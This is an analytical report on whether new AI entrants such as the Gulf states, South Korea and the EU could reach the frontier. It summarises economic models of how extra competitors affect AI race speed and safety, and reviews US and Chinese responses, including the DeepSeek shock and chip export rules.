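War has made the 5 GW plan riskier. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and an Iranian military video in April named Stargate as a target. The UAE is now revising the plan, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The new design would spread the capacity over smaller sites, some of them underground and with air defences. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so dispersal would make the UAE less useful for building frontier models, though the sites could still run models for users.

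The UAE also develops models, including Jais and K2 Think, and offers them to countries that cannot build their own. Its researchers built the first K2 Think, released in 2025, on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, but based a 2026 version on their own model. A country can thus replace a foreign model fairly quickly, but replacing American chips would take much longer.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes Humain systems with Nvidia and AMD chips that already serve customers. Humain wants 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Its latest agreement with Nvidia covers up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The 84 MW is 5% of the 2027 target, and only 14 MW of it was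 due before the end of 2026.

Much of this capacity is for foreign customers. Humain has set aside 50 of the 84 MW for an American customer, which The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. Nebius, an AI cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at a separate site in Neom from late 2027. Humain wants to rely less on its owner's money, and it needs such tenants to attract investors. In November it signed financing deals worth $667 million with Infra, a Saudi infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

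The Gulf and Korean cases show that a country's compute is a poor guide to how good its models are. The first part of Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia covers about 6,000 chips and 14 MW, or about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could run about 85,000 chips, roughly 85 times what Seoul gives each of its teams. Yet no Emirati model scored above 40 in August, while Korea's Motif 3 reached 47. Foreign tenants will use most of the Abu Dhabi chips, and building a frontier model also takes experienced researchers.

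### India, Japan, the United Kingdom and Russia

India is mainly a host with ambitions to become a fast follower. In 2024, its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, and it has since made tens of thousands of AI chips available to researchers and start-ups at subsidised rates. In February 2026, one of those start-ups, Sarvam, presented a model with 105 billion parameters, compared with 750 billion in LG's latest model. American companies are investing far more in India than its government. Google announced $15 billion for a data-centre hub in October 2025, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion two months later.

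Japan is stronger in materials and chip-making equipment than in AI models. It is trying to return to advanced chip production through Rapidus, a state-backed company founded in 2022 that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. Japanese media reported in late 2025 that the government planned to spend about a trillion yen over five years on domestic AI, including a very large model.

Many people who work on frontier models live in the United Kingdom because much of Google DeepMind is there. But Google, an American company, owns the laboratory and decides how to use its compute. The government's best-known machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Ministers have promised a twentyfold increase in public AI computing power by 2030.

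None of these countries had a model on Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2026, which contained only American, Chinese and Korean models when OhmyNews reported on it in August. Russia was also missing. Sber and Yandex develop Russian models, but sanctions prevent them from legally buying the best chips.

### Announced capacity and working capacity

Announcements are a poor guide to what an entrant could do during a slowdown in the next year or two. The table shows how far several of the largest plans have progressed.

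| Entrant | Working or under construction | Announced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Two 100 MW buildings enclosed, with installation under way in August 2026 and progress unclear in October | 5 GW | Khaleej Times, The National |
| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia and AMD systems in service, with 14 MW more due by the end of 2026 | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 | TelecomTV, EnterpriseAM |
| European Union | 19 smaller AI Factories, no gigafactory under construction | Up to seven gigafactories | Qazinform, Fakti.bg |
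| South Korea | 768 B200 chips of state support per team in early 2026 | About 1,000 per team | Newspim, Kyunghyang Shinmun |

The UAE could have 200 MW in service by the end of 2026, which is 4% of the planned campus. The rest still needs money, electricity, tenants and chips, and the chips need American export licences. A plan of this size may affect how Washington and Beijing see the competition, but it adds no computing power until the equipment is running.

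Figures in gigawatts are not comparable either, because a gigawatt of new chips does far more computation than a gigawatt of old ones. Some companies also quote the capacity of a site, while others quote only the power its computers draw.

### What the entrants say they want

South Korea says it wants its own models to secure its access to advanced AI. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, said in August that competition between advanced models was intensifying and that countries had begun to control exports in their own interest, according to OhmyNews. He concluded that South Korea needed its own high-performance models for national security and economic sovereignty. His ministry is considering replacing the contest, which picks a few winners, with a programme that would let Korean developers compete directly with frontier companies. Of the governments discussed here, South Korea's has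 said most directly that it aims to reach the frontier.

The European Commission also talks about sovereignty, along with resilience and industrial strength. But in September von der Leyen endorsed calls to pace frontier AI, and The Brussels Times reports that eight member states backed a call at the UN General Assembly for control of frontier models. The EU therefore looks more like a possible party to a slowdown than a competitor that would take advantage of one.

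The UAE wants influence and customers. Al Olama expects a few models to dominate the world and describes Stargate as a centre for international alliances. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said the campus could serve about half the world's population. He has also said, "The UAE is all in on American tech." Saudi Arabia hopes to sell computing power produced with cheap energy.

India's programme is meant to make AI in India and make it work for India. Japan wants to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and Britain wants to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker". None of these programmes has superintelligence as its declared aim. The clearest exception is a company, Japan's SoftBank. Its head, Masayoshi Son, said in 2025 that he wanted it to become the leading platform provider for artificial superintelligence within ten years, but he is pursuing this largely by investing in OpenAI.

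A government with no interest in superintelligence could still see a US-China slowdown as a good time to catch up if it wants AI sovereignty because it fears losing access to foreign models.

### Could any of them reach the frontier alone?

No single entrant could soon reach the frontier without American or Chinese chips, models or cloud services. South Korea has more of what this would require than any other entrant. It makes memory chips, Samsung can manufacture advanced processors, and Motif designed its model and much of its training software itself. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, but FuriosaAI's chips are built to run finished models rather than train huge ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

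A coalition of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could cover more of the supply chain, since together they have the lithography, factories, memory and materials. They would still have to replace Nvidia's designs and the American software and tools that chip-makers use throughout the process. Even ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California. Rapidus allowed five years between its founding and mass production, even with technology from IBM, an American company. A coalition that started today without American help would be unlikely to have enough chips for frontier training before the 2030s.

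Regional competitors could build advanced models much sooner if they keep their access to American chips. South Korea might match the best models of August 2026 during 2027, although the leaders will have better ones by then unless they slow down. The EU is unlikely to train a frontier model in a gigafactory before 2029. The UAE could have enough hardware sooner, but it would need many more experienced researchers, and the tenants of its data centers would have to agree to give up the chips.

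These estimates could be too cautious if better algorithms sharply reduce the compute a frontier model needs. Export controls would also do little about chips an entrant already has. If the United States stopped all chip sales, South Korea could not easily expand its computing capacity, but its teams could keep training for years on the B200s they already have.

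## Does another competitor make everyone build faster?

If Washington and Beijing respond to South Korea or the Gulf states by building AI faster, the frontier will advance sooner even if neither newcomer ever reaches it. Economists have studied for decades how competitors respond to an extra rival, mostly with companies in mind, and their models give different answers. An extra rival usually raises the total effort in a race, but it can make each existing competitor work harder or less hard, and a weak enough rival makes no difference.

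### A contest for one prize

Suppose that n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of everything they spend. Economists call this a Tullock contest. If one rival spends x and the others together spend A, it can expect to earn

V × x/(x + A) − x.

It gains by spending more until the last unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when VA/(x + A)² = 1. If the rivals are all alike, A equals (n − 1)x, so each of them spends (n − 1)V/n². With a prize of 100, the results are:

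| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

The third rival raises total spending by a third, but each of the original two spends 11% less because an extra unit of spending raises its chance of winning by less when the others spend more.

Which effect matters more for AI depends on how freely methods spread. If every project learns from the others, progress depends on total spending, so the third rival speeds it up. If progress depends instead on the largest single training run, it could slow slightly, because the best-funded project now spends 22.2 instead of 25.

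A new competitor will probably be less efficient than the leaders. Suppose each unit of work costs it 1.5 times what it costs them. The two leaders then spend about 24.5 each, just under the 25 each they spent without it. The new competitor spends about 12, which buys it 8 units of work and a 14% chance of winning. If its costs are twice theirs, it stays out. The leaders already spend 50 between them, so its first unit of work would add 100/50 = 2 to its expected winnings, the same amount the work would cost.

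A government might enter anyway. South Korea, for instance, would secure its access to advanced AI even if it didn't come first. State subsidies and cheap electricity can also bring an entrant's costs closer to the leaders'.

The leaders are not equal either. Suppose the United States has costs of 1 and China has costs of 2, because it has fewer good chips. The United States does 22.2 units of work and China does 11.1. If a third country with China's costs joins, American work rises to 24 units and Chinese work falls to 8. An entrant could therefore speed up the American programme and slow down the Chinese one, at least if both governments cared only about the prize.

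### Patent races

A Tullock contest leaves out time, which matters in a patent race, where several firms work on the same invention and the first to succeed gets the whole reward. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm makes a single investment at the start. The firm then has a constant chance of success each month, which is higher the more it invested. Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows, yet the first success comes sooner because more firms are trying.

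A year later, Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) had each firm pay for its research month by month until one of them won. With that change, each firm invests more when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde concluded that Loury's result depended on how he specified the costs.

A numerical example shows how much this matters. Let the prize again be 100, ignore interest, and let a firm's chance of success rise with the square root of what it invests. (The monthly rate is 1% times the square root of an up-front investment, or 3% times the square root of monthly spending.)

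| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Up-front costs:** each firm's investment | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Expected time to first success | 14 months | 10 months |
| **Running costs:** each firm's monthly spending | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Expected time to first success | 17 months | 9 months |
| Each firm's expected spending over the whole race | 16.7 | 13.3 |

If firms pay their costs up front, adding a third firm lowers the value of each investment but not its cost, so the original two invest 11% less. If they pay as the race goes on, a third firm will probably make the race end sooner, so a firm that raises its monthly spending expects to pay the higher amount for fewer months. It also gains less by going slowly, because another firm is likely to win first. Each firm therefore spends 44% more per month, but less over the whole race.

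Data centres involve both kinds of cost. A government or company pays for land, buildings, grid connections and chips before it can train anything, as in Loury's model. A rival that appears after that money is spent can affect only later decisions. But chips age quickly, and developers keep paying for electricity, researchers and new training runs. A country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying, which is closer to Lee and Wilde's model. Loury's model probably suits a host that builds one large campus better than it suits OpenAI or DeepSeek, which have to keep replacing their AI systems. If so, a serious new developer is more likely to speed up the leading developers than to discourage them.

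Both models assume that every firm can buy as much as it wants. But the few companies that make advanced AI chips cannot expand production quickly. If they have already sold the year's output, an order from Abu Dhabi takes chips that someone else would have used. More projects then share the same compute, and the largest may be smaller than it would have been. Over several years, the extra demand gives chipmakers a reason to build more factories, so entry could still raise total compute.

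### Do laggards give up?

In both patent models, no firm is ever ahead, because each month a firm either succeeds or stays where it was. The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers dropped that assumption in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, two rivals advance step by step towards a finish, partly by luck. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together. A follower that falls far behind largely gives up, and the leader can then relax.

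If this describes AI, an entrant that starts far behind has little effect on the leaders and may not try hard for long. It might also delay entering the market. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes do this to learn from their rivals' experiments. Fast followers in AI already do something similar.

Other evidence is less reassuring. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between two firms in which the leader can pause but the follower always races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind became more willing to take the unsafe option. This is only weak evidence about governments, since the participants were playing for small stakes. The finding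 also doesn't contradict Harris and Vickers, because their laggards decide how much effort to make, while the participants decided how much risk to take. A country that fell behind could cut its AI budget and still skip safety tests in the projects it keeps.

### How extra teams affect safety

A faster race is most worrying if it leads developers to neglect precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

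A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the most capable team leads the next one by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own safety slightly below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The second team is content to lose as long as

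(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level, s, to its lead divided by the enmity between competitors (Δ/e), or chooses complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, it takes only a fifth of the possible precautions and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead lets it choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%.

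To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Let µ and e both be 1. The n capabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. The leader's advantage is the gap between the top two teams, so it averages 1/(n + 1). The average risk of disaster is therefore

1 − 1/(n + 1),

which is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. More teams make it more likely that the leader has someone close behind it. The increase gets smaller with each addition, because five teams are already crowded together.

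These percentages are high partly because of the value chosen for µ. When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When µ is higher, skill matters more relative to recklessness, and the risk is lower. With µ at 6, the risk is 16% for two teams and 22% for three. A third team still raises the risk, but the model gives no way to tell which value of µ fits AI.

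### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues consider a race in which no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Every team then chooses the same safety level, s, and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

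The table compares the average risk of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know, again with µ and e equal to 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows nothing gains little from a small cut in safety, because the cut probably won't decide the race. A leader that knows its rival is just behind must give up nearly all its precautions or lose. Sometimes the teams learn that they are far apart, and the leader can then be careful, but in this model the close races add more risk than the uneven ones remove. If µ rises to 2, two teams that know nothing take full precautions and face no risk, while two fully informed teams still face an average risk of 42% because they sometimes find that they are close.

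Adding teams generally increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, since a strong team expects to win anyway. If capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With µ at 6, the risk falls from 3.7% with two teams to 3.1% with three.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of work they published in 2024, argue that the danger of information in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends on the extreme assumption that a team ahead by any amount is certain to win. Real projects depend on luck, and a slightly weaker team may find the better method. Emery and colleagues therefore let the chance of winning rise gradually with the size of the lead. A lead of 0.1 might win 99% of the time in a very decisive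 race but only 55% of the time in a noisy one, where cutting corners to gain 0.1 would bring little benefit.

They find that sharing information about capabilities increases the danger only when the race is highly decisive. In noisier races, teams that learn they are far apart relax, which reduces the danger more than learning they are close increases it. AI development looks fairly noisy, since both algorithms and compute affect who is ahead. But if the first superintelligence gave its owner a permanent advantage, even a small lead at the right moment could decide the outcome.

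The difference between information about conduct and information about capability matters for talks between Washington and Beijing. Learning that a rival is keeping its promises can make it easier to hold back, while learning that the rival is three weeks behind may make it harder.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous when the losers' safety matters too, because laggards take fewer precautions than leaders and every team has an incentive to rely on the precautions of others. Their model has only two players, so it cannot show what a third would do. It does suggest that an entrant with no hope of winning could still be dangerous if its systems were powerful enough to cause serious harm.

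### More projects with the same resources

Some newer models account for scarce compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when another firm enters and total resources stay fixed, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

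Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

In a simple example, three firms can try to build an AGI that would be worth 100 to the winner but has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 200 for every firm. Even for a firm that is sure to win, building it has an expected value of 50 − 100 = −50. But if two rivals are going ahead, a firm that stays out can expect −100, while one that joins with a one-in-three chance of winning can expect about −83. Joining is better unless it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about seven percentage points. A government could reason the same way if it thinks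 its own programme adds little to a danger others have already created.

The effect of a new competitor also depends on what kind it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety first can lead private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country developing a similar project. Extra resources can also make each firm safer when there are few firms, because each has enough to pursue both speed and safety.

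Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that each new lab brings its own compute. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab gains by arriving early because it discounts later rewards and because an early arrival improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of every lab.

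Gan defines a lab's hurdle as the smallest reduction in danger that would make it accept an extra month of delay. He measures this in hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. When there are more labs, each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from, so its hurdle rises.

| Labs | Hurdle for one month's delay | Compute used to raise capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
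|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, because these figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that three labs would behave as the scenario assumes. He also models labs inside one country, where a government could impose a common rule.

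Whether another lab makes the others build faster depends partly on how the danger grows. The table assumes that the total danger stays the same if more labs work at the same pace. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount, the hurdle is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 8.0% with four, so a fourth lab would make each of the others slightly more patient. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, because there are more projects that could go wrong.

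A larger field can also make it harder for one lab to slow the others by slowing down itself. When one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large enough compared with the value each lab keeps if it loses. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but it must be more than three times that value with three labs and more than eight times with four.

### Which entrants would change the race

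How close an entrant is to the lead matters more than how many entrants there are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, only the top two teams affect the outcome. If enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 0.8 and its closest rival's is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. A newcomer with a capability of 0.3 changes nothing, but one with 0.7 makes the leader cut its safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk of disaster from 70% to 90%.

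South Korea's best model trailed both the American and the Chinese leaders in August 2026, so by this logic it added little pressure at the frontier. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the industry's supply chain, cites Epoch AI data in which developers outside the United States and China produced only 17 of the 164 frontier models of 2025. Most entrants are even further behind than South Korea, but one that supplies compute to a leading developer can speed up progress at the frontier without having a good model of its own.

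An entrant also matters more if the winner takes everything. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study an agreement in which the winner gives away part of its gains. If the winner gave away half and the losers valued those gifts as highly as winning, enmity would fall from its maximum of 1 to 0.5. With three teams, the average risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model would then drop from 75% to 53%, lower than the 67% for two teams that don't share. In Gan's model, halving how much the prize depends on who arrives first cuts the risk with three labs from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing one lab would. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise.

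Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate developers who copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Reckless developers dominate when the final prize is close and far larger than the profits along the way, unless the chance of a setback is high. If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off being careful once the chance of a setback exceeds 33%, but careful developers dominate only above 78%. Han and colleagues report that the main results also hold with more developers.

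How much another competitor matters therefore depends on what Washington thinks it is competing for. If the goal is a world that runs on American technology, as David Sacks put it, a Gulf state that buys Nvidia chips is a customer. But any country that might build superintelligence is a threat if Washington wants to get there first and be beyond challenge.

Leaders respond to what they believe about an entrant, which may be wrong. Emery and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller privately urged the American government to delay so that scientists could check whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The government continued partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Emery and colleagues also note Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear Germany would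 lose the war.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that governments today may find safety measures harder to accept if they think other countries are not taking comparable ones. An entrant can encourage that belief before it has built anything. In the example above, a leader who wrongly thought the newcomer was at 0.7 instead of 0.3 would still cut its own safety level to 0.1. American officials could make the same mistake if they took the Abu Dhabi campus, a site full of foreign tenants' chips, for a rival programme.

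## How have Washington and Beijing responded to new competitors?

Neither government has clearly sped up its own AI programme because of South Korea, the Gulf states or any other entrant. Instead, both have competed to supply these countries, Washington mainly with chips and Beijing mainly with models. The best-documented shock from an unexpected rival came from a company in China.

### The DeepSeek shock

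On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou backed by a hedge fund, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download it, along with a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it. DeepSeek also offered R1 through its own service for $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1.

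The figure that alarmed investors was $5.6 million, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier as the cost of the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek based it on 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800s, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

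On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed so few. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

Sam Altman called R1 impressive and promised to bring some OpenAI releases forward. Four days after the crash, OpenAI released o3-mini, its first reasoning model for free users. That release was already planned, since Altman had said before R1 appeared that o3-mini was about two weeks away. DeepSeek probably influenced OpenAI's openness more than its speed. Altman said that month that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about sharing its models, and in August it released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

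American officials focused on chips. Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had got around export controls. In April, Washington began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but in July it agreed to let sales resume.

None of the four largest American spenders cut its plans. Microsoft kept to the $80 billion it had announced in early January for the year to June. Meta announced $60–65 billion after R1's release but before the crash, and raised the range in April. In the first week of February, Alphabet announced $75 billion, well above what analysts had expected, and Amazon announced about $100 billion.

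Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked the Jevons paradox on the day of the crash to explain why cheaper AI might not reduce spending. The paradox is named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If the cost of an answer halves, total spending rises by half when people ask for three times as many answers, but falls by a quarter when they ask for only one and a half times as many. Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly argued that companies would use any savings on training to build more capable models.

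DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and Washington already saw China as its rival. The American reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model therefore shows how leaders respond to a surprise from an existing rival, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a competitor from a new region. If a laboratory in Seoul had released R1, American officials might well have welcomed it as a success for an ally that buys American chips.

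### From rationing chips to selling them

A week before R1 appeared, the outgoing Biden administration had tried to limit how much computing power other countries could build. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. It extended American licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

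The rule sorted countries into tiers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it placed 18 countries in the first tier and allocated chips to others country by country. The standard allocation for a middle-tier country such as the UAE was about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, through 2027. Approved data-centre companies could have more, subject to security conditions and further limits. The rule also made an exception for small orders, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

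Days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Kharon quotes the administration as saying that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". At the same time, Mondaq reports, the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules. Washington was making it easier for other countries to buy American chips and riskier for them to buy Chinese ones.

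Trump was in the Gulf that week. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. G42's 100,000 chips a year would have been twice the diffusion rule's standard three-year allocation for the whole country. Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each.

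Washington then turned these one-off deals into a programme. A July 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of American chips, models, software and security. It also directed federal lenders to help finance these packages. In December, the administration launched Pax Silica, a group of partner countries that aims to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals.

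Officials defended this approach by arguing that if America refused to sell, China would take its place, but for chips that was not yet true. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers. The UAE alone hoped to buy more than twice that many each year. China could become a serious supplier later, but in 2025 America could have sold the Gulf far fewer chips without losing many orders to Huawei.

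### What Beijing offers instead

China has had few chips to spare, so it offers models, training and membership in a new organisation. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), the same month as Trump's export order. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them and describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

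Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference there the next day. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked how the world could achieve "AI for all when the divide keeps widening". Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* reports that he called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. Xi presented China's coalition as a rival to Pax Silica without naming the United States. He also called for measures against loss of control over AI.

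The practical commitments are modest. China will provide 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for people from developing countries over five years, according to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). If all of them went to the 29 signatories, each would get about 34 places a year. China also plans cooperation centres with regional groups including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These could help governments and companies use AI, but would not enable anyone to train a frontier model.

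China's open-weight models and low prices matter more. A start-up in Jakarta can download a Chinese model, adapt it to Indonesian and run it without Beijing's permission. But it still needs chips, and outside China those are usually American. Wider use of Chinese models can therefore increase sales of Nvidia's hardware.

This part of the offer may shrink, as Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models. Countries that had built services on earlier versions could keep using them but would fall further behind the frontier.

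### Why supplying partners enlarges the buildout

A partner's orders, like any extra demand, raise the total number of chips only once factories expand. Until then, supplying partners with chips can still enlarge the buildout, because the partners contribute electricity and money.

Electricity has the quickest effect. Suppose an American company owns 100,000 chips that will stay competitive for five years, but must wait two years for a grid connection at home. If it can plug them in immediately in Abu Dhabi, it gains two years, or two-fifths of the chips' useful life, to train or run its own models. The best American models may therefore improve even though no Emirati company has come close to matching them.

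The Gulf agreements also bring money into the United States. The UAE promised to build or finance data centres there at least as large and powerful as those on its own soil. If it kept that promise and completed its 5-gigawatt campus, it would build or finance at least another 5 gigawatts in America. The net addition would be smaller, because other investors would have paid for some of those sites anyway.

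Rivalry between Washington and Beijing makes each less willing to restrict what it supplies to new competitors. Washington has less reason to limit a partner's chip purchases if it thinks Beijing would supply the partner instead, and Beijing has less reason to restrict its models if American companies would gain the users. The United States also dropped the diffusion rule, which would have held back several entrants before any slowdown and could have limited what outsiders built during one.

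### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies ended up using some of the chips Washington allowed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as American controls on China tightened. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in these neighbouring countries.

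The Commerce Department first dealt with chip purchases, confirming in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that sales to the foreign operations of Chinese companies need a licence. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this requirement had existed since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* attributes the loophole to the department's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the diffusion rule, and adds that nobody knows how many chips went through it.

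The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers renting advanced chips, was filed on 16 November and took effect on 19 November. It makes four main changes.

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Services that only recommend products or content are exempt.
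- Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a foreign designer does not need a licence.
- The bureau formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

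The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's operations per second with their precision. By the White House's earlier estimate for 1,700 chips, that is about 760 H100-generation chips. It is about 330 of the newer B200s, a third of what South Korea gives each team in its national contest. In 90 days, 330 B200s could do less than an eighth of the computation Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4.

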